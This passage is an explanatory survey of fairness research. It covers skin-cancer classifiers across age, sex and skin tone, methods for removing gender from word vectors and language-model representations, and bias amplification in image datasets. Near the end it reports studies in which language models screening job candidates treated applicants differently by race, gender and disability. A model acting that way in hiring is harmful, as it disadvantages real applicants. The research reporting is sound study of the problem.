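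Part of the young patients' advantage may come from how the researchers drew the groups. In the youngest group, malignant lesions came mainly from patients near age 50, while benign ones came from patients of all ages up to 50. A network that could estimate age from the skin could use that estimate as a clue to the diagnosis. The reinforcing network trained on mostly old patients estimated age quite well in the youngest group, with a correlation of 0.71 between predicted and actual age.

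The team then tested the networks, without retraining, on two outside collections. Performance fell sharply on 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil, and less on 1,011 dermoscopic images from the same Atlas that Bissoto and colleagues had used. On the Brazilian set, the networks still performed best for the youngest patients, but now performed about equally for the other four age groups. The gaps between women and men were smaller on the Atlas images than on the ISIC ones. On both outside sets, the adversarial networks trained mostly on women performed better for women, which they had not done on the ISIC images. A mix of patients that gives equal accuracy on one collection may therefore not do so on another.

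### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a model's error for each group into three parts, which helps explain why more data closes some gaps and not others. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the information available, for example because two lesions look identical in a photograph and only one is malignant. Bias, in this technical sense, is the error that comes from the type of model, such as a straight line fitted to a curved pattern. To measure it, one would compare the best possible prediction for each patient with the prediction the model would make most often if it were trained on many different samples. Variance is the error that comes from the particular training sample, because a model trained on other patients would have made different predictions.

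For group a, with N for noise, B for bias and V for variance,

errorₐ = Nₐ + Bₐ + Vₐ

and the gap between two groups is

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions, the variance term needs a correction, because a model that departs from a wrong answer is right. Adding similar patients still reduces variance but not noise.

Chen and colleagues also describe how a group's error falls as its number of examples n grows, approximately following a curve of the form α/n^β + δ. Here δ is a floor consisting of noise and any bias that remains with unlimited data. In an invented example, group A's error is 0.10 + 2/√n and group B's is 0.18 + 3/√n.

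| Images of each group | Error, group A | Error, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.102 | 0.183 | 0.081 |

With n images of each group, the gap in error is 0.08 + 1/√n, so it stays above 0.08 however large n gets. Collecting 22,500 images of group B and only 400 of group A would close the gap, giving both groups an error of 0.20. But group A's error would then be much higher than it needs to be, and collecting more images of group A would open the gap again.

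Some error will remain however many similar pictures are added. If this error differs between groups because of noise, Chen and colleagues recommend measuring additional variables, which for skin lesions might mean taking a sharper image or recording whether the mole has changed. If it differs because of statistical bias, a more flexible model may help. They prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors across them without extra information or worse predictions for someone. Their analysis assumes that the labels are correct, so it does not address prejudiced or mistaken diagnoses.

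The researchers tested these ideas on census data and book reviews. In the census data, a model that predicted income missed high earners at different rates among women and men, and this gap fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. From fitted curves, they predicted that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Among managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men, and the researchers suggest that more detailed job categories might help. For a model that predicted book ratings from review text, they estimated that collecting more reviews of books by women might eliminate the gap.

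The largest group in a dataset doesn't always get the most accurate predictions. In one intensive-care dataset, 71% of patients were white, but predictions of death were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3%.

This framework helps explain some apparently conflicting evidence about sex. According to Raumanns and colleagues, Sies and colleagues (2022) tested a skin-cancer classifier approved for sale, whose training data came mostly from men, and found no statistically significant difference between the sexes on a balanced test set. The classifier was trained on more than 150,000 images, compared with about 3,500 in the experiments of Raumanns and colleagues, who think the difference in size explains the different results. This is plausible, because even a minority of that many images can be large enough to make the variance small. So an unbalanced dataset is not by itself proof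 of an unequal model. But the two studies also used different models and test images, and nobody has shown how the gap between the sexes changes as the same dataset grows.

A balanced dataset doesn't guarantee that a model will work equally well for every group either. Raumanns and colleagues cite a study by Klingenberg and colleagues (2023) in which a network trained to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans of equal numbers of women and men performed markedly better for women.

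### Testing on dark skin

Dermatologists usually describe skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type 1, the lightest, to type 6, the darkest. Images of cancer on dark skin are scarce, partly because the disease is rarer in people with dark skin. *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022) cites rates of 1.0 melanoma per 100,000 black people and 23.5 per 100,000 white people. Missed cancers still matter a great deal, because ten-year survival is 73% for black patients and 88% for white patients.

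*Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021) measured the problem with Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a dataset assembled from Stanford's clinics. Every lesion had a biopsy, so the labels don't depend on a doctor's reading of the photograph. For each lesion on dark skin (types 5 and 6), the team looked for one on light skin (types 1 and 2) with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age. The first version had 440 usable images, nearly half from each group. The table gives the AUCs of three existing classifiers.

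| Classifier | Its original test | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin | Common diseases only, light | Common diseases only, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 93–94% | 64% | 55% | 68% | 70% |
| DeepDerm | 88% | 61% | 50% | 64% | 55% |
| HAM 10000 | 92% | 72% | 57% | 75% | 62.5% |

All three classifiers did much worse on DDI than on their original tests, even for light skin. The margins of error for light and dark skin overlap, but the difference in cancers found was statistically significant for ModelDerm, which found 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin, and for DeepDerm, which found 69% and 23%. HAM 10000 found only 4% overall, because its cutoff between benign and malignant worked badly on the new images.

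Daneshjou and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make a model reliable across groups: GroupDRO and two that push the network to produce similar features for every group. None significantly narrowed the gap, and the AUC for dark skin stayed at 50% or lower. The team blamed the lack of diverse training data rather than the methods. But the training images had no skin-type labels, so the researchers grouped them by source and diagnosis, hoping that skin tone differed between sources. The lack of labels might therefore have contributed to the failure, along with the lack of diverse patients.

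The final version of the study, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), reports the best evidence that diverse data helps. Fine-tuning the classifiers on DDI, which means continuing their training on the new images, closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. The dataset had grown to 656 images by then, which is still small, and all of them come from one hospital system, so the result may not carry over to other clinics. The study also found that dermatologists did worse on dark skin, which matters for anyone collecting more data because dermatologists often supply the labels.

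Training on equal numbers of images of each skin type doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, combined DDI with Fitzpatrick17k, a larger collection, and trained networks on 165 images balanced by skin type. The AUC was 83% for types 1 and 2, 86% for types 3 and 4, and 93% for types 5 and 6, the darkest. Training only on types 1 and 2 raised the AUC for those types to 87%. The test had only 50 images per group, and one group's images may have been easier to classify.

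### Skin tone or disease?

Some researchers doubt that skin tone is the main reason these classifiers fail in new clinics. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, a Google study, found no association between demographic factors and errors by either the AI or dermatologists, but several types of skin condition were associated with AI errors. Adding training data for rarer conditions was among the steps that helped the AI adapt to the study's 2,500 Stanford cases. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) also found only a small effect of skin tone in the DDI dataset.

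Daneshjou and colleagues' own figures partly support this. Excluding uncommon diseases raised the overall AUCs of all three classifiers and eliminated ModelDerm's gap. ModelDerm was trained on images of white and Asian patients, while the other two were trained on images of mostly white patients.

The contrast between a lesion and the surrounding skin may matter too. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) reports that skin tone made almost no difference to model performance when contrast was high, but a significant difference when it was low. Most lesions are dark, so they tend to stand out less on dark skin. Patients with dark skin would therefore still be at a disadvantage, but the finding suggests collecting more low-contrast images of every skin tone.

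By contrast, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review that pooled results from many studies, estimates that AUC is 7 points lower for darker skin. These findings can all be true. DDI matched its patients by disease to isolate the effect of skin tone, but in ordinary use the diseases also vary from clinic to clinic, and that variation may cause more of the errors than skin tone does. A hospital that wants a classifier to work for its patients probably needs training data with a wider range of both skin tones and diseases.

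### Labels that depend on the lighting

Balancing a dataset by skin tone requires knowing each patient's skin tone, and the usual labels are poor. The Fitzpatrick scale measures how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, not its color. Shah and colleagues point out that a person's Fitzpatrick type never changes, even though tanning changes their skin tone. The original scale also had no categories for darker skin.

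Large collections such as ISIC mostly lack even these labels, so researchers estimate them from the pixels. They use the individual typology angle,

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

where L is the lightness of the skin in the picture and b is how yellow it is. An angle above 55° counts as type 1, 41° to 55° as type 2, and so on down to type 6 at 10° or less. Suppose a patient's skin has a lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 15. The angle is 45°, which is type 2. If a dimmer photograph reduces the lightness to 55 and changes nothing else, the angle is 18°, which is type 5.

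Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried to limit this problem by sampling eight small patches near the edges of each image and using the lightest. On Fitzpatrick17k, their labels were within one type of the human labels for 61% of the images, compared with 53% for an earlier method. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that labelled every image "type 2" would be within one type for 77% of the malignant images. *LesionTABE* (Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu, 2026) counts 2,158 of these, of which 1,651 are types 1 to 3. The human labels are also unreliable, since they came from people without dermatology training. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in Fitzpatrick17k at more than 30%.

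Wrong skin-tone labels affect every method that uses them. Reweighting may give extra weight to dimly lit pictures of light skin, and an adversarial network may remove information about lighting but keep information about skin tone. Random labeling errors also make the accuracy gap between groups look smaller in tests, because they mix the groups. If a classifier is right for 90% of light-skinned patients and 70% of dark-skinned patients, and a fifth of each equally large group has the wrong skin-tone label, the measured figures are 86% and 74%, which shrinks the apparent gap from 20 points to 12.

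The measured accuracy gap also depends on the number of skin-tone groups. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) tested the same networks with three groups and then six. The average gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups rose from 10.4 to 16.6 points. Some of the increase is arithmetic, because merging groups averages out their differences and very small groups give erratic scores.

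### Reweighting and unlearning skin tone

Another study from the same university, *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025), shows how erratic those scores can be. It tested networks on 1,585 images of type 1 skin but only four of type 6. Reweighting the training data by skin type raised one network's accuracy on type 6 from 25% to 75%, a gain of two images, and lowered another's from 50% to 25%, a loss of one.

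Their alternative compares the spread of skin colors in each image with that of a typical training image, without using categories, and gives more weight to unusual images. This also picks up rare colors within a skin type. It was meant to weaken the correlation between how common a color was in training and how accurate the network was on it. The results depended heavily on the network and on the formula for comparing colors. In one case the correlation went from −0.43 to almost zero, while in another it rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The images came from a collection whose makers had digitally adjusted the colors, so the measured skin tones may be wrong.

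Unlearning has had modest success. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained a network on skin types 1 and 2 and tested it on darker skin, using the human labels. Combining two unlearning methods raised the AUC from 87.2% to 88.3% for types 3 and 4, and from 83.5% to 85.3% for types 5 and 6, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 3.7 points to 3.0. They then used their automatic labels to unlearn skin tone from ISIC images. On a set of mostly Korean patients, the AUC rose from 76.8% to 80.9% with the best method but fell to 74.0% with another. These tests didn't compare skin tones within a collection, so they can't show whether the gap between light and dark skin changed.

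LesionTABE, a system by Mexia Diaz and colleagues, combines one of the same unlearning methods, Turning a Blind Eye, with a model already trained on 438,000 pairs of skin images and descriptions. To measure fairness, they took malignant and benign lesions separately, divided the lowest share of correctly identified cases in any skin-tone group by the highest, and averaged the two ratios. A score of 1 means the shares are equal across groups. On photographs from Brazil, an ordinary network scored 0.42, the pretrained model without unlearning 0.47, and LesionTABE 0.56. Accuracy also improved.

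But the margin of error on LesionTABE's score was 0.11, and the Brazilian set had only five images of malignant lesions on type 5 skin and one on type 6. If the calculation treats type 6 as a separate group, the result for that one image can reduce half of the score to zero. On the internal test, which had more dark-skinned patients, LesionTABE scored 0.82 and the ordinary network 0.77.

### Synthetic patients

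Because real images of disease on dark skin are scarce, some researchers generate synthetic ones. Raumanns and colleagues cite Ktena and colleagues (2024), who used a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture. Adding its images to the training data made classifiers fairer for three quite different kinds of medical image: tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs.

Synthetic patients are most useful when a dataset has enough real examples of a group to train the generator but too few to train the classifier. They can't show how a disease looks on dark skin if the generator's training data has no examples of it. Recoloring a photograph of a light-skinned patient has a similar limit, because skin cancer can look different on dark skin in ways other than color. Paxton and colleagues describe one method that makes 180 color variations of each image, but its developers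 did not justify their choice of colors.

Generators may also produce too few images of dark skin, or images that are unreliable for diagnosis, according to evidence cited in the review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* notes that existing generators often miss rare diseases and some skin tones. The paper trains its main models on DDI because Fitzpatrick17k has noisier labels than the task allows, and its expert-checked portion has only 364 images. DDI's first version had 48 malignant lesions on dark skin, so a generator that relies on it has few real examples of those cancers to learn from.

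## Removing gender from word vectors

Gender in text at first seemed easier to isolate than skin tone in medical photographs, which is hard to separate from the lighting and the disease. In 2016, researchers published a simple formula that removed much of the gender information from word vectors, the lists of numbers that many language programs of the time used to represent words. Many programs could share one set of vectors, so correcting the vectors could help all of them at once.

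A training program makes word vectors by going through a large collection of text and adjusting each word's numbers according to the words that occur near it. Words with similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors w and v, written w · v, is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

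The differences between vectors also capture how words are related. "Man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", so a program can solve the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to x". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with "homemaker". They used 300-number vectors derived from Google News articles to generate 150 pairs of words related like "she" and "he", then asked ten American crowd workers to rate each pair. For 29 of the pairs, including "nurse" and "surgeon", at least half the workers saw a stereotype. A search engine that used these vectors might rank John's web page above Mary's in a search for computer science students, even if the pages were otherwise identical.

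### One direction for gender

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for where the vectors stored gender by taking ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracting one vector in each pair from the other. The differences pointed in different directions, partly because some words have other uses, as in "man the station", but a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them. The researchers called this the gender direction, g, and gave it length 1.

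Words such as "brother" and "queen" are gendered by definition and should stay that way. The researchers picked out 218 of these with the help of a dictionary, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449. Every other word lost its gender component:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

Here w · g measures how far the word's vector points in the gender direction. The formula subtracts that component and then stretches the vector back to length 1.

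Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, with g = (1, 0), "she" at (1, 0) and "he" at (−1, 0). "Nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8), so its similarity is 0.6 to "she" and −0.6 to "he". Subtracting its gender component leaves (0, 0.8), and stretching that to length 1 gives (0, 1). Its similarity to both "she" and "he" is now 0. But "receptionist", which started at (0.8, 0.6), also moves to (0, 1), and "captain" moves from (−0.8, −0.6) to (0, −1). The similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" rises from 0.96 to 1, while "captain" is still on the opposite side. Anyone who knows that "receptionist" is stereotypically female can still guess from this similarity that "nurse" is too.

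A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both are equally close to every neutral word, such as "babysit". This removes a useful distinction, because only "grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation".

After both steps, the share of generated analogies that crowd workers found stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to x" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and they did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues also knew that gender could link neutral words to each other. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. The edit moved "receptionist" out of the five occupations closest to the softball end of the softball-football axis, though "bookkeeper"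 stayed in. The researchers had no reliable way to measure such indirect links in general.

### Confining gender to one number

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, trained new vectors instead of editing old ones. They reserved the last number in each vector for gender, so that a medical program, for example, could keep it and other programs could drop it. Training minimized the sum

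J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the ordinary training error, which measures how badly the vectors predict which words occur together. J_D falls as the last numbers of male words, such as "father", move away from those of female words. J_E penalizes a neutral word if the rest of its vector points in a gendered direction. It adds up (v_g · w_a)² over the neutral words, where w_a is a word's vector without its last number and v_g is the average difference between male and female words' vectors, also without the last number.

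The gender component of occupation words averaged 0.080 with ordinary vectors, 0.052 with the new vectors and 0.019 with the 2016 edit. But the new vectors were much better for distinguishing words that are gendered by definition from words that are gendered by stereotype. When the vectors were used to choose which of four word pairs matched "he" and "she", the choice was a pair gendered by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress", 97.7% of the time with the new vectors and 84.1% with the edited ones.

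### Guessing the gender that was gone

Both methods defined bias as a word's component in the gender direction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued that reducing this component mostly hid the bias. They labeled words as male or female according to the original vectors and tested whether the debiased vectors still revealed those labels.

In the first test, a program sorted the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters by similarity alone, and the researchers checked how well the clusters matched the labels. In the second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 labeled words and used it to predict the labels of 4,000 others. In the third, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbors had originally been male and correlated that count with the word's own original bias, then repeated this for professions alone.

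| Test | 2016 edit, before | 2016 edit, after | 2018 training, ordinary vectors | 2018 training, new vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier guesses gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbor correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbor correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows, so most of the information had survived.

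Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three association tests devised by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan. The tests check whether women's names are closer to words about family or the arts, and men's names to words about careers, mathematics or science. For each test, Gonen and Goldberg calculated the chance that randomly regrouping the words would produce an association at least as strong. The chances were about 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467 for the 2016 edit, and all below 0.01 for the 2018 vectors. All six associations were still statistically significant, though these figures don't show how much weaker they had become.

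The reason is that most of the similarity between two words has nothing to do with the gender direction. One can split it into two parts:

w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + w⊥ · v⊥

where w⊥ and v⊥ are what remains of the vectors after the subtraction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average gender component of 0.08 for 327 occupations. For two typical occupations on the same side, the first part is only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. If their similarity was 0.5 before the edit, it is (0.5 − 0.0064) / (1 − 0.0064), or about 0.497, afterwards. Pairs with little else in common, such as "receptionist" and "softball", can change much more, but most words keep their old neighbors. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

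A debiasing method can hide a bias without removing it. The bias then no longer appears on the measure that the method targeted, but a program can still reconstruct it from other features, which no program could do if the bias were gone.

### Does it matter if a program can recover gender?

Gonen and Goldberg worried that a classifier trained on an employer's biased résumé-screening decisions might learn to favor some words typical of men's résumés, and then favor other words with similar vectors, without ever using "he" or "she". They didn't build such a classifier, so their results show that this discrimination is possible but not that it would happen.

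If vectors contain no information about gender, a program whose only input is those vectors can't use gender. But, as the audit with pasted microscope lenses showed, a model doesn't necessarily rely on everything a classifier can detect. Some of the gender information Gonen and Goldberg recovered also isn't stereotypical. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and any useful set of vectors would put words about clothing or bodies near each other.

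Zhao and colleagues had already tested both methods in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", "he" is the CEO, which fits the stereotype. Replacing "he" with "she" makes the sentence go against it. With ordinary vectors, the program scored 76.2% on sentences that fit stereotypes and 46.0% on those that didn't, a gap of about 30 points. The 2016 edit reduced the gap to 15.7 points, and the 2018 vectors reduced it to 20.5, or 16.1 without the gender number.

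Methods that left gender easy to recover from the word vectors still halved an unfair difference in a task that used those vectors. This task may suit these methods unusually well, however, because it depends on links between occupations and pronouns, which the methods weaken. A résumé classifier could rely on links between neutral words, which the methods may leave in place.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias measured in word vectors predicts unfairness in the applications that use them. They made vectors more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by adjusting the vectors afterwards, and used them to train hundreds of models to resolve pronouns in English or detect hate speech in English and Spanish. In most conditions, the vectors' scores on association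 tests did not correlate with unfairness in the application, or correlated negatively. The researchers recommend testing the application directly.

Katô and Miyao (2024) objected in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that tests of word vectors and tests of applications had often measured different biases. When they took the words for the vector test from the application's dataset, they found moderate to high correlations with some measures of application bias, but little or none with others. Bias in the vectors can therefore be a useful warning if it concerns the same words and groups as the application, but neither a high nor a low score on the vector test can replace a test of the application.

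### Removing more than one direction

Gonen and Goldberg's criticism prompted more thorough methods. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which can remove gender information from more than one direction. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from a weighted sum of the numbers in each vector. It then removes the direction of those weights from the vectors, so that the classifier can no longer predict gender, trains another classifier on what remains, and so on.

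After 35 rounds on a common set of vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions defined by hand, from pairs such as "she" and "he", reduced it only to 80.7%. The clusters no longer matched gender, and the three associations with names were no longer significant. The type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance. But a small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the neighbor correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

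The researchers also tried INLP on 393,423 online biographies, which a classifier used to predict people's professions. For each of 28 professions, they compared how often the classifier recognized it for women and for men, then combined the differences into one number, where 0 means equal treatment. With vectors from BERT, an early language model, INLP reduced this number from 0.184 to 0.095, but it also lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

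Repeated removal may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection blocks linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs the neighbors of random words less. INLP did better on the association tests, but most of its effects came after it had blocked linear classifiers. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that INLP removes subtler forms of bias.

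*Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) applied the adversarial approach also used for skin lesions to vectors for 1,312 words, trained on the text of Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. After the 2016 edit, clusters matched gender 88.9% of the time and the neighbor correlation was 0.693. After adversarial training, the figures were 66% and 0.431. One short book is too little text to show whether this would work for a full vocabulary, and Kenna did not test whether the vectors still captured meaning.

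### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), a method that needs no repeated training. It rests on a proof that linear predictors get no useful information about which group a vector belongs to if and only if every group has the same average vector. A linear predictor's output for a vector x is b + w · x, so its average output for a group depends only on the group's average vector. If the averages are equal, the predictor gives women and men the same output on average. With any convex loss function, including the error measures normally used to train linear classifiers, replacing each group's outputs with their average never increases the expected error, so a constant guess is at least as good as the predictor.

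LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the direction in which the rescaled group averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

The guarantee is exact, but it covers only linear predictors, convex losses and the data that LEACE was fitted on. It may not hold on new data. Suppose that a vector has one number, which is 0 for every man, −1 for half the women and 1 for the other half. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would change nothing, but a program that squares the number can tell every woman from every man. Even a simple cutoff beats guessing. If half the group are women, calling everyone above 0.5 a woman and everyone else a man is right 75% of the time. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the share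 of right answers is not a convex loss.

*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting gender without damaging other information in the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain gender in encrypted form.

On the biographies, LEACE reduced the gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158.

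*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that suggests why. If group and job are associated, making the groups' overall averages equal must either destroy the linear information about the job or leave linear information about the group among people with the same job. The 200 invented cooks and mechanics illustrate the second outcome. Suppose a score is 1 for every cook and 0 for every mechanic. The average is 0.7 for women and 0.3 for men, because more of the women are cooks. Subtracting 0.2 from every woman's score and adding 0.2 to every man's makes both averages 0.5. But female cooks now score 0.8 and male cooks 1.2, so the score reveals the sex of anyone whose job is known.

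They tested this on 85 pairs of attributes in images of celebrity faces, and LEACE left this kind of information in the vectors of all four models. Their alternative makes the groups' averages equal within each category, but accepts that the category itself still carries some information about the group. INLP had used a similar idea on the biographies, training each round's classifier on people from a single profession.

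### Erasing concepts from language models

Fixed word vectors are now mostly of historical interest. Language models compute new vectors for each word in its context and pass them through many layers. Researchers can debias the text these models learn from, and can also edit the vectors inside the model.

Nonlinear erasure has improved. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from older word vectors to nearly chance by keeping fewer dimensions. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained one network to compress a vector into a new one that is statistically independent of gender, and a second to rebuild the original from the new vector plus the person's gender. If the second network succeeds, the new vector has lost only information about gender. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, gender accuracy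 fell to about 56%, close to chance, while profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with about 61% for the best previous method at the same level of erasure. With a small Llama model, gender accuracy was still about 63%.

The method is proven to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering gender only if the reconstruction is perfect and the new vector is fully independent of gender. The proof also assumes that gender is unrelated to everything else in the vector, but gender is related to profession. Simai and colleagues say erasure is "not a fairness guarantee".

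Linear edits can nevertheless substantially change decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told language models to screen job candidates without discriminating. The models showed little bias in simple tests. But when the researchers added details such as a company's description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favoring women over men and Black candidates over white ones.

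The researchers then found directions for race and gender inside the models, using a separate set of artificial examples. For a direction u, they changed each internal vector v to

v′ = v + (b − v · u) u

where b is halfway between the average values for the two groups. The 2016 edit would have set this component to zero, but doing that made some models unable to give valid answers. Moving it to the midpoint typically reduced the bias to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a percent for some models and by 1 to 3.7% for others. The edit doesn't have to make gender unrecoverable to be useful, as long as the decision no longer depends on it.

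Debiasing has to cover the right groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that 29 language models favored women and Black candidates but penalized disabled ones. It traced part of this to alignment training, the stage meant to make a model behave as its developers want. That training shifted the models' internal representation of disability toward lower chances of being hired, and those of gender and race toward higher ones. Removing gender and race would leave the penalty for disability in place, and cleaner training text might not prevent a bias that arises later in training.

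Separating stereotypes from facts is also still difficult. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) edited twelve layers of a language model to remove gender stereotypes while keeping factual gender information, such as the meaning of "mother". By the paper's own measure, the edit erased about 99% of the stereotypical signal in each layer, but also 54% to 69% of the factual signal.

Bias can also remain hidden. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction inside language models that represents a person's expertise. Strengthening or weakening it changed how often the models hired candidates. Values along this direction differed by race and gender even where the models' hiring decisions did not directly show a difference.

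## Balancing men and women in image datasets

Researchers can edit word vectors after training, but for photographs the more obvious fix is to balance the dataset beforehand, so that a model does not learn to link cooking, for example, with women. In experiments, balancing has weakened such links but often not removed them, probably because photographs contain many clues to gender that the balancing did not account for.

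### Models more biased than their data

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) showed that an image model can exaggerate the bias in its training data. The researchers used two image collections, imSitu and COCO. Each photograph in imSitu has labels for an activity and for who is doing it. The labels in COCO cover 80 kinds of everyday object, so the researchers took people's gender from the captions.

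For each activity or object o and gender g, they calculated a bias score

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c counts how often the two occur together and the sum covers both genders. In imSitu's training photographs, men made up 33% of the people cooking. When the model labeled new photographs, men made up only 16%, so the bias score of women for cooking rose from about 0.67 to 0.84. To measure bias amplification overall, the researchers took the majority gender for each activity or object and averaged the increase in its score. The average was 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects. Activities that already had a majority of at least 70% grew more lopsided still, by 7.2 points on average. The people in the training photographs for "tuning" were 88% men, and in the model's predictions they were all men.

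For example, suppose that 70% of the cooks in a dataset are women, and that the person's sex is clear in only half of the photographs. A model trained to minimize errors will guess "woman" for every unclear photograph, because that is the most likely answer. It will therefore label 35% + 50% = 85% of the cooks as women, which exaggerates the imbalance even though each guess is sensible.

Zhao and colleagues corrected the model's predictions instead of the data. They adjusted its answers for the whole test set together, aiming to bring the gender ratio for each activity within 5 points of the training ratio. This cut average amplification from 4.2 to 2.5 points for activities and from 4.0 to 2.1 for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the method can only bring bias back down to the level in the original dataset, and it works only for models that predict a person's gender.

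### Guessing gender from a list of objects

Many image models list the objects in a picture or name the activity without mentioning gender. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) examines whether such models also amplify bias, and whether balancing the data prevents it. It uses a measure that doesn't require the model to name a gender, called leakage, which is how accurately someone could guess the gender of the person in a photograph from the labels alone.

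The guesser is a small neural network called an attacker. For a dataset of N photographs, the leakage is

λ_D = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(Yᵢ) = gᵢ]

Here Yᵢ stands for the correct labels of photograph i, gᵢ for the person's gender and f for the attacker. The bracket equals 1 when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong. In the invented dataset of 200 cooks and mechanics, an attacker that guessed "woman" for every cook and "man" for every mechanic would be right 70% of the time, so the dataset leakage would be 70%. After balancing, it would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

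Model leakage, λ_M, is the same calculation with the model's predictions in place of the correct labels, and with a new attacker trained on those predictions. Comparing the two directly would be unfair, however, because models make mistakes, and even random mistakes destroy some of the information about gender. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the model's predictions, and measured the leakage again. Bias amplification is the difference at equal accuracy a:

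Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

Accuracy was measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of all the correct labels that the model finds.

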